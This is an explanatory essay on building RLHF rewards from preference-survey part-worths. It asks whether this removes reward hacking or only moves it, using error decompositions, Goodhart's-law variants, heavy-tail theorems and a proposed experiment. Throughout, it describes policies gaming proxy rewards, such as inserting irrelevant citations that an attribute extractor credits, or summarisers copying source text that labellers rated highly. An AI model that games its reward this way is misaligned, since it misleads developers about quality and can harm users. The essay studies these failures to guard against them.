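# Does Anchoring Rewards to Survey-Estimated Preferences Remove Reward Hacking or Move It?

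## How a reward is built from a preference survey

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output, a reward function scores it with a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, which is in effect a rule for producing outputs from prompts. The method suits tasks whose goal can be written as a formula, such as the score in a video game. Good writing is harder to score. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert illustrates this with two short chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. No formula determines which poem is better, whereas a question about who is president of the United States has a right answer.

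Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the missing formula with people's judgements. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. In one example, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. A neural network, the learned reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any whole text a single score. In the last step, the language model, or policy, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce answers that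 score higher.

The score is a proxy reward, which developers use in training because they cannot consult people about every output. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the difference between an output's true value, meaning how well it does what developers want, and the reward the proxy gives it. They define reward hacking as a shift in the policy during training towards outputs that raise the proxy reward and lower the true value. A broader definition also includes gains in the proxy reward that leave true value unchanged. The problem dates back to the first uses of RLHF on language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained summarisers on 60,000 human comparisons. The models copied whole sentences from the source text, and the human labellers rated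 the results very highly. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb the labellers relied on.

One proposed protection against reward hacking is to anchor the reward to a survey of people's preferences. Researchers use the survey to estimate how much people value each describable property of an answer, then score the policy's text by the properties it has. Whether this survey-anchored reward removes reward hacking or moves it elsewhere depends on how each step works.

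### Measuring how hard a policy pursues its reward

A flawed reward does little harm if it is optimised only lightly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as optimisation increases. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human labellers with one large, fixed reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, and this growing gap between the two is called overoptimisation.

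Researchers use two measures of optimisation pressure in experiments of this kind. The simpler one is the n in best-of-n sampling, in which the model drafts n answers to the same prompt, the proxy scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is returned. Pressure rises with n, from none at n = 1 to a setting like n = 1,000, where the returned answer has to outscore 999 others. The model itself does not change, because the optimisation happens only in the selection.

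The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which also works when training does change the model. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives output y, and π₀(y) for the same probability under the starting model. Then

KL = sum over all outputs y of π(y) × log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, taken over the trained policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically. If every answer the trained policy gives is 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is the natural log of 20, or about 3.0.

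A formula links the two measures. Gao and colleagues computed the divergence of best-of-n sampling as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking each possible answer from 0 to 1 by the share of the starting model's answers that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of n draws lands at position u with density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winning answers. It grows slowly with n, from 0.6 for n = 4 to 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

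*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence can be smaller than the formula's value but never larger. In the extreme case where a model always gives the same answer, the best of 1,000 drafts is that same answer, so the true divergence is zero, while the formula gives 5.9.

Developers also use the divergence to discourage the policy from drifting far from familiar text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents the standard training objective as maximising the policy's average reward minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the fine-tuned starting model. But KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve and to overoptimise. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting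 either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

### From choices to part-worths

The survey part of the pipeline comes from economics. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, Lancaster (1966) proposed that people have preferences over the characteristics of goods, not the goods themselves. The summary to Lancaster's 1976 reprint defines a good as something that yields several characteristics in fixed proportions. On this view, readers value a health leaflet for its accuracy, clarity and brevity, and two leaflets differ in worth because they have different amounts of each.

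Daniel McFadden supplied the statistics in the 1970s. The Nobel Prize (2018) background document on his work gives the argument. Each person picks the option with the highest utility, but the analyst observes only part of what goes into that utility. So the utility of an option is a sum of two terms, one that depends on attributes the analyst can see and one that looks random from outside. McFadden assumed that the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption the chance of choosing A over B takes a simple form, the logit:

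P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B))),

where U_A and U_B are the visible parts of the two utilities. Equal utilities give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

McFadden tested the approach on BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. By his account in Access Magazine, the official forecast gave BART about 15% of all work trips. His team surveyed travellers before the opening and forecast 6.3%. The observed share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden added that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would take the bus. A forecast can be accurate in total even when its separate weights are wrong. Such errors matter in a reward because a policy can respond to each weight separately.

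A choice experiment, also called conjoint analysis, is designed to produce the data for such a model. Researchers describe each option by a handful of attributes, each of which takes one of a few levels. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, presents a survey platform that accepts at most six attributes with two to four levels each, because beyond six respondents tire quickly and the required sample grows. The design varies the attributes independently, or nearly so, which lets the analyst give each attribute its own weight. In everyday choices, attributes are correlated. A steroid injection for shoulder pain, for instance, tends to bring quick relief and a high chance of relapse, so a patient's actual choice does not reveal which of the two mattered. Versloot, Veldwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for conservative treatment of shoulder pain*, gave 312 people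 12 choices between invented treatments, in which injection, relapse risk and speed of relief could each change without the others.

*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) shows the whole procedure on a topic close to AI training. The team searched the literature, consulted experts in three rounds and tested the wording on 100 women. They settled on six attributes: accuracy, ease of reading, monthly cost, collection of background data, practical usefulness and type of content. These allowed 3,200 possible chatbots, too many to show anyone, so the team used a balanced selection of 25. In each task, a respondent chose one of two chatbots or neither.

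The team used the answers of 957 women to estimate weights of 1.085 for very practical information, 0.940 for complete accuracy and 0.907 for text that is very easy to understand, each measured against that attribute's reference level. Each yuan of monthly cost lowered utility by 0.095. Dividing one weight by another gives the rate at which the women would trade one attribute for the other. For example, complete accuracy was worth about 9.9 yuan a month to them (0.940 / 0.095).

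Such weights are part-worths. *ConjointNet* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which the utility of an option is the sum of its part-worths:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_m x_m.

Each x records whether, or how strongly, the option has an attribute, and each w is the part-worth of that attribute. Analysts fit the weights by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences in utility affect the choices, so adding a constant to every option's utility changes nothing. The scale of the weights depends on the random terms, so more erratic choices make all the weights smaller, even if people's priorities stay the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China*, estimated a weight of 0.81 for easy language among 340 young adults. That weight can't be compared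 directly with the 0.907 in the chatbot study because the two are on different scales, so a comparison between the surveys has to use ratios of weights within each survey.

### A reward for health answers

Suppose that an assistant answers health questions, and that a choice experiment has yielded four part-worths. All four numbers are invented for illustration:

- 1.0 for citing a source that supports the answer
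- 0.6 for plain language
- 0.4 for naming a next step, such as when to see a doctor
- −0.2 for every 100 words of length

The logit model converts each weight into a predicted share of choices. If two answers differ only in that one cites a supporting source, 73% of respondents would choose the one with the source. The share would be 65% for an answer that differs only in using plain language, 60% for one that differs only in giving a next step, and 45% for one that differs only in being 100 words longer. An analyst fitting the model works backwards from the choices. If 73 of 100 people choose the sourced answer, the estimated part-worth of a source is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.0.

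In a choice experiment, the researcher assigns the attributes of every option and so knows them. A policy generates unlabelled free text, so the pipeline needs an extractor, a model or rule that identifies a text's attributes. For length, the extractor can be a word count, but deciding whether a source supports the answer takes a capable language model or a person. Brauner's platform can run this step in reverse by giving a language model a list of attribute levels and having it write a description that matches them.

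For example, an answer might be 200 words long, use plain language, name a next step, and cite no source. The extractor outputs these four attributes, and the program multiplies each by its part-worth and adds the results to get the reward.

| Attribute | Part-worth (invented) | Extractor's report | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting source | 1.0 | none | 0 |
| Plain language | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 |
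| Next step | 0.4 | yes | 0.4 |
| Length | −0.2 per 100 words | 200 words | −0.4 |
| **Reward** | | | **0.6** |

A rival answer has 300 words and a supporting source, but it uses technical language and gives no next step. Its reward is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the model predicts that 55% of people would prefer the first answer. Adding a supporting source to the first answer without making it longer would raise its reward to 1.6. Under these weights, one supporting source offsets the penalty for 500 words, a trade-off that perhaps nobody had in mind when answering the survey.

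Training then proceeds as in RLHF, except that this sum replaces the learned score. In best-of-16 sampling, the assistant drafts 16 answers to a patient's question, the extractor processes each one, and the assistant sends the draft with the highest sum. In reinforcement learning, the policy gradually becomes more likely to write answers with high sums.

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) describes the closest existing pipeline. A language model follows written instructions to score each answer on a set of separate features, and a logistic regression finds the weights that best predict which of two answers people preferred. This pipeline already has the feature extractor and weighted sum that a survey-anchored reward needs, but its weights come from judgements of whole texts, with whatever combinations of features those texts happened to have. A survey-anchored reward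 takes its weights from choices in which a researcher deliberately varied the attributes.

### The same logit with different inputs

A learned reward model uses almost the same mathematics as a survey-based reward. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one text to another depends on the difference between their scores. Rawat points out that this is a binary logit and traces current training methods back to McFadden's work. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from the same Gumbel assumption. Both kinds of reward are fitted by maximum likelihood, and both capture only differences in score. Replacing a learned reward model with a survey therefore does not provide a sounder theory of choice, and if the logit describes people's choices poorly, both approaches have that flaw.

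A learned reward model and a survey-anchored reward differ in what goes into the formula and who chooses it. The learned model takes in the whole text, and no one specifies which properties it should use, so it can use any that help predict the labellers' choices. A survey-anchored reward takes in only attributes that researchers listed before the policy generated any text.

Human ratings reflect a good deal that preference surveys do not ask about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much various attributes of an AI answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The survey did not ask about length, formatting or the language of refusals, yet among answers to the same prompt, such features tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures the researchers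 had designed to match the surveyed attributes. A network trained on those ratings can learn to reward formatting. The health reward above gives no credit for formatting, because it is not among the four attributes. That protects against one kind of padding, but a layout that helps a patient find the dosage also goes unrewarded.

The two rewards also come from judgments of different material. In the standard pipeline, as Rawat describes it, people compare answers that the fine-tuned starting model wrote, so the reward model learns most about text like that model's. Respondents in a choice experiment see descriptions of answers. Their choices do not depend on how any particular model writes, but they have judged the phrase "cites a supporting source" rather than a paragraph containing a citation.

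### Why anchor the reward

The first attraction is the small number of weights. The health reward has four, whereas the smallest proxy reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments had 3 million parameters. With four weights, anyone can work out by hand which answer would score highest and judge whether it is a good one before training starts. That calculation is impossible for a neural network that scores whole texts. A short sum has fewer places for an unnoticed loophole, although its form, its estimated weights and the extractor's readings can all still be wrong.

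Developers can also inspect a short list of named weights. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) argues for decomposed rewards on the grounds that models that predict preference scores directly are black boxes and are prone to reward hacking and unintended bias. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) notes that the loopholes trained models exploit can be hard to detect and eliminate. With a survey-anchored reward, a developer who sees scores rising can check which term is responsible. If the whole gain comes from the source term, the developer knows to read the citations. Choice experiments also normally report a margin of error for each weight. In the chatbot study, the 95% confidence interval for the weight on complete accuracy ran from 0.624 to 1.255.

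The remaining reason is that the weights come from people outside the training loop, and the policy's outputs play no part in estimating them. A learned reward model also usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it, but its comparisons come from a model's own drafts, and in later rounds developers may collect new ones from the policy they have just trained. Wang, Tian and colleagues count this mutual adjustment of policy and evaluator among three forces behind reward hacking, because over repeated rounds the two can develop the same blind spots instead of removing them. Some developers have another AI model do the comparing, and Rawat notes that the preferences in the reward then no longer trace back to a sample of people. Survey weights do, so an outsider can ask who was in the sample, what the questions were and how the answers were turned into numbers. No published experiment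 has yet trained a policy on a survey-based reward and directly measured whether overoptimisation declines, so the case for anchoring rests for now on how the reward is built.

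## Three sources of error in the reward

A survey-anchored reward can go wrong in three places. The extractor can misread the text, the survey can yield the wrong weights, and an answer's worth may not be a weighted sum of the listed attributes at all. A short piece of algebra keeps these apart. Let U be the true value of an answer, a the list of attributes it really has, and â the list the extractor reports. Let b be the true part-worths and b̂ the survey's estimates of them. A dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, so the reward is b̂·â. Then

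reward − U = b̂·(â − a) + (b̂ − b)·a + (b·a − U).

The term b̂·(â − a) is measurement error, (b̂ − b)·a is estimation error, and b·a − U is misspecification. The three terms add up to b̂·â − U because b̂·a and b·a cancel.

Take the health reward with its four invented part-worths. An answer has 200 words, uses plain language and names a next step. It also cites a journal article that has nothing to do with the advice, and the extractor credits it with a supporting source. Suppose that patients dislike length more than the survey suggested, so that the true part-worth is −0.3 per 100 words instead of −0.2. Finally, the answer gives a wrong dose, which none of the four attributes covers, and its true value is −0.6. Correcting one mistake at a time splits the total error of 2.2:

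| Score | Value | Error removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as computed, b̂·â | 1.6 | |
| With the true attributes, b̂·a | 0.6 | 1.0 (measurement error) |
| With the true part-worths as well, b·a | 0.4 | 0.2 (estimation error) |
| True value, U | −0.6 | 1.0 (misspecification) |

The split depends on two conventions. The first is a definition of "true part-worths" for cases where value is not a weighted sum. The natural choice is the weights a survey would yield if an unlimited number of people answered exactly according to what they value. The second is the order of correction, which matters when two mistakes fall on the same attribute. If the true part-worth of a source were 0.7, the undeserved credit of 1.0 could count entirely as measurement error, or as 0.7 of measurement error and 0.3 of estimation error. Under the identity, all of it counts as measurement error.

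The zero point of U is also arbitrary, because choices show only differences in utility. The gap between reward and true value is therefore meaningful only as a change from the starting model to the trained one.

The identity is only algebra, so it holds for any numbers. An error shared equally by every answer would do no harm, because it would not change which answer scores highest. The important question is how each term behaves once a policy searches for high rewards.

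### How a search enlarges the errors

In one standard kind of training, which uses a KL penalty of strength λ, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that this changes the average of any quantity, including true value and each of the errors, by exactly its covariance with the rescaled exponential weight, taken over the starting model's answers. Covariances add, so the growth in the gap is the sum of three covariances, one for each term of the identity. An error that has no covariance with the weight adds nothing to this growth, whereas one concentrated among high-scoring answers adds more as the penalty weakens.

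Errors tend to be concentrated in high-scoring answers because each answer's score includes its error. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's health answers contain an irrelevant citation, that the extractor credits each citation with 1.0, and that the answers are otherwise alike. With λ = 1, the best policy includes such a citation in 23% of its answers. With λ = 0.25, it includes one in 86%. The average measurement error is then 0.86, up from 0.10 in the starting model, although the extractor is no worse.

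Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the loss from training on a proxy instead of the gold reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. In their experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical optimum, while common training algorithms fell well short. The formula therefore describes best-of-n better than it describes a typical training run.

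Whether true value falls as the errors grow depends on how the two are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case in which value and error both follow bell curves. Write V for the variance of true value, E for the variance of the error and C for their covariance. Among answers above a high score threshold, each further point of reward brings

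(V + C) / (V + E + 2C)

points of true value. With V = 1, E = 0.5 and C = 0, that is two thirds of a point, and the remaining third is error. They prove that true value keeps rising whenever V is larger than E, even though the correlation between reward and value fades to zero among the top scorers.

If the error varies more than the value does, higher reward can go with lower true value. With V = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5, true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of reward. The covariance would be negative if faking a quality left less room for the real thing, as when an answer includes irrelevant citations instead of advice.

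### When one reward can be hacked relative to another

A stricter test is whether a proxy could ever mislead, whatever path training takes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average of one reward while lowering the average of the other. The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that has volume, which roughly means that the set contains some policy and all the policies close to it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Sets with volume include the set of all policies that choose their outputs at random, the set of policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.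 The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

The condition is strict because a policy can mix its answers. If three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 2 and a proxy scores them 0, 1.5 and 2, the proxy ranks the answers correctly. But it can still misrank policies. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has a higher average true value than one that always gives the middle answer (1.2 against 1), but a lower average proxy reward (1.2 against 1.5). To rank every mixture correctly, the proxy has to preserve the relative sizes of the differences in value between answers as well as the order of the answers.

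The condition is easier to meet when the set of policies is restricted. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which correspond to attributes. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is safe. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it favours cleaning the two lesser rooms (worth 2.5 together) over cleaning the most valuable one. An error in one weight is therefore harmless up to a size that depends on the other weights.

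A language model samples its answers at random, so the severe version applies to it. Part-worths estimated from a finite sample will almost never be exactly proportional to the true ones, and even exact part-worths would fail if value were not a weighted sum. No realistic learned reward, survey-anchored or not, is unhackable in this sense, so the definition can't separate the two kinds. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the only conflict involves a good policy that the proxy fails to reward and training would never find, and a hackable pair won't necessarily lead to hacking.

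### Good fit on ordinary answers

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how developers choose rewards. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, such as the starting model. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, the designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which is sensible given how people normally drive. In this simulation and in tests on pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF, the correlation held for the base policy but broke down under optimisation, and true reward fell below the base policy's.

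A good fit at the start gives little protection, because average error weights each answer by how often the starting model writes it. Suppose the reward overrates one draft in 10,000 by 5 points and scores the rest correctly. The average error is 0.0005, which would pass any validation test. But if the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts is selected, the batch will include at least one overrated draft 63% of the time, and the extra 5 points will usually make it the winner.

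Theorists state the problem in terms of regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best available one in true value. *The Perils of Optimising Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues) shows that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues that applies directly to surveys, because it concerns a reward that is a weighted sum fitted to logit choices by maximum likelihood. The estimated reward converges on the true one as data accumulate, but a policy trained on the plain estimate can still fail. Training on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the reward where the data leave it uncertain, succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

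Laidlaw and colleagues instead change the penalty from the KL divergence to the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability over the starting model's outputs. This helps because, by a standard inequality, optimisation cannot shift the average of an error by more than the error's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A policy that always gave the one-in-10,000 answer would have a KL divergence of 9.2 but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. In every environment they tried, penalising changes in the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces led to better true reward, and the chi-squared version was less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

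### Rare answers with enormous errors

The KL penalty remains the usual defence, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when it fails. They treat the reward as true value plus an error, and their result depends on how often the starting model produces extremely high scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every s above zero.

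If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target average reward, however high, and any divergence from that model, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high reward level t and raising the probability of answers scoring above t to c/t. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The resulting divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those answers became more likely.

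Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. A policy could gain 10 points on average by scoring above 1,000 in one answer out of 100, with a divergence of 0.15, or by scoring above a million in one answer out of 100,000, with a divergence of 0.0003. If the chance of scoring above t is exp(−t) instead, each of these policies has a divergence of about 10, so making the exploit rarer no longer reduces the divergence.

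When the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, such policies earn unlimited reward while their true value ends up no higher than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning only that all the optimisation was wasted. They also prove that if error and value are both light-tailed and independent, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

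Independence is a demanding assumption. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard bell curve, and the error averages zero at every level of value. But only mediocre answers, with values between −1 and 1, have any error, and its standard deviation is 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average value as 0, but the algebra gives 1, the top of the mediocre band. On either figure, extreme optimisation stops producing better answers.

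They sampled two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings of text on one of them found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised average reward by less than 0.03. They therefore suspect that gold reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because of dependence between error and value, rather than heavy tails.

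*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also shows that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the error follows a power law and tends to be large where true value is small. In that case, true value falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. A thin tail is therefore not enough to protect true value if the error is largest where value is lowest.

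### What a ceiling on the score changes

A survey-anchored reward can avoid the heavy-tail problem by giving every attribute a fixed set of levels, which puts a ceiling on the score. The health reward cannot exceed 2.0, since length is its only attribute without a limit, and length lowers the score. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain in reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence when the reward's tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. Any reward confined to a fixed range meets this condition. Among answers of equal length, health scores span a range of 2, which limits the gain to 2 × √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.0003, enough for a gain of 10 points in the heavy-tailed example, then allows a gain of at most about 0.02.

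The protection depends on how the developer codes the attributes. If the health reward gave 1.0 for each source instead of 1.0 for having one, adding citations would raise the reward without limit. Capping can also introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range, which leaves it no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

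A ceiling on the reward does not limit harm. In the identity, U appears only in the misspecification term, which is unbounded above if true value can be arbitrarily low. The health reward gives the same score to a correct dose and a lethal one, so a policy can raise its score within the permitted range while wrong doses become more common. The heavy-tail theorem also applies to harm. If a few of the starting model's possible answers are extremely harmful and the distribution of harm is heavy-tailed, some policy very close to the starting model does enormous harm on average. A capped reward does not push training toward that policy or away from it.

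Compressing the reward scale does not change which draft scores highest, so best-of-n sampling returns the same draft whether scores run from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 2 million. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that even true reward lies between −1 and 1, and still derives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy ends in catastrophe. The paper defines catastrophe as doing much worse than a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes.

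Under the theorem's conditions, a safe proxy must contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Four part-worths, each accurate to one part in a thousand, hold about 40 bits, though the choice of attributes and the training of the extractor add more. The theorem covers rewards that depend only on outcomes in the world, not on how the agent brings them about. A reward whose attributes describe results, such as whether the patient recovered, is much closer to that case than one that scores the wording of an answer.

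### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

These results are all instances of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. These kinds do not correspond to the three terms of the identity.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Where it can enter a survey-anchored reward |
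|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so selection also favours the difference between them | Sampling noise in the part-worths; random extractor mistakes |
| Extremal | The link between measure and goal changes at extreme values | Part-worths applied beyond the surveyed levels; an extractor faced with unusual text |
| Causal | Measure and goal go together, but raising the measure does not raise the goal | A source that people value only as a sign of accuracy |
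| Adversarial | Someone games the measure | Text that fools the extractor; influence over the survey |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. It describes this kind as the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for the luck that probably contributed to a high score. Extremal failures are harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

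The shape of the gold-reward curve helps distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues show that if independent bell-curve noise were the only problem, gold reward would always rise with the proxy, but more slowly. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so they attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures, as the policy's answers moved away from the reward model's training text.

Choice experiments have their clearest advantage over learned reward models in dealing with causal failures. Gao and colleagues give the example of a learned reward model that comes to reward length because informative answers happen to be long. A choice experiment varies length separately from the other listed attributes, so the estimate for length does not include their value. But it does not separate listed attributes from unlisted ones. If accuracy is not listed, someone who reads "cites a supporting source"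 may picture a more accurate answer, and the weight on sources will then include some of the value of accuracy.

### A test for removed, reduced or moved

An experiment could settle whether anchoring removes reward hacking or moves it by optimising a learned reward and a survey-anchored one equally hard, from the same starting model and on the same prompts, and comparing both with one gold reward that stands for true value. For each proxy, the gap at a given optimisation pressure would be the rise in proxy reward minus the rise in gold reward. To put the scores on a common scale, the experiment could follow Gao and colleagues, who shifted each reward so that the starting policy averaged zero, then rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's choices as closely as possible. Without the rescaling, doubling every part-worth would widen the apparent gap without changing which draft wins.

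Both rewards should also rest on the same number of human choices. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, a policy trained on M comparisons with a divergence budget of K can gain at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true values and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, a law of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward.

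Their model assumes that every response has its own independent value, so a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the pair. A survey-anchored reward instead applies the part-worth of a source to every answer the policy could write. If value really is a weighted sum, a few thousand choices provide information about far more answers than the survey covered, but if it isn't, the error spreads just as widely.

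Putting equal optimization pressure on both rewards is difficult. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing pressure across training methods, so both rewards need the same method, and best-of-n with the same n is the simplest. But a short list of attributes produces many ties. For answers of equal length, the health reward's three yes-or-no attributes allow at most eight different scores. If 5% of drafts get the top score, the best of 1,000 is in effect a random pick from that 5%. Its divergence is log 20, or 3.0, instead of the formula's 5.9, and a larger n doesn't increase it. The anchored reward might then show a small gap merely because ties had prevented further selection.

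A reward that gave every answer the same score would show no gap, so the comparison has to include the gold reward each policy reaches. A smaller gap counts in favour of anchoring only if gold reward does not also fall.

Suppose the learned reward's gap at n = 1,000 is 1.2 points. Anchoring has removed the hacking if the anchored reward's gap is near zero, say 0.05. It has reduced the hacking if the gap has shrunk, say to 0.5, and moved it if the gap is still about 1.2 but comes from a different source. Anchoring can also reduce and move the hacking at the same time, for instance if the gap falls to 0.5 and nearly all of that comes from the extractor.

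To find the source of the error, the experimenter rescores the winning answers as in the table for the wrong-dose answer, first with the true attributes and then with the true part-worths. The experimenter then subtracts the starting model's average for each term. This is easy in a simulation, where the experimenter sets the true values. With real people, annotators can check the attributes of a sample of answers, and estimates from a much larger survey can replace the true part-worths. But if the survey's questions are biased, the larger survey repeats the bias, and the calculation wrongly assigns it to misspecification.

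The learned reward has no extractor to check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes such a model as typically ending in a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the text, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. When these features replace the listed attributes, measurement error is zero by definition, and retraining on far more labels separates estimation error from misspecification. Some change in the source of error is therefore built into the comparison, so we can conclude that hacking has moved only if the total gap has also stayed about as large.

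## Qualities the survey leaves out

Misspecification is the error that would remain even with an error-free extractor and unlimited survey respondents. It arises when an answer's value depends on something that a weighted sum of the listed attributes cannot express. A choice experiment does protect against the related fault of rewarding a property that only correlates with what people want.

### What independent variation secures

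Ordinary preference data come from answers that models happened to write, and good properties tend to occur together in those answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. The developer wants to know how people's choices would change if one property of an answer changed and the rest stayed the same. Data can show this only if every combination of properties appears at least sometimes, a condition they call latent positivity. For example, complete answers are rarely short, so ratings of ordinary answers give little evidence of how people weigh completeness against brevity.

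They tested what happens as the condition comes close to failing. They used a public dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated choices from a known rule that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and the rest to instruction-following. They then trained reward models on the texts and the choices. When the two scores were uncorrelated in the training data, the model picked the better of two new answers 69.3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, it did so 67.6% of the time, so an ordinary validation test would barely have shown a problem. But on answers where the two scores tended to move in opposite directions, the same increase in training correlation lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. A policy in training can easily produce answers that break such a correlation by raising one quality and letting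 the other drop.

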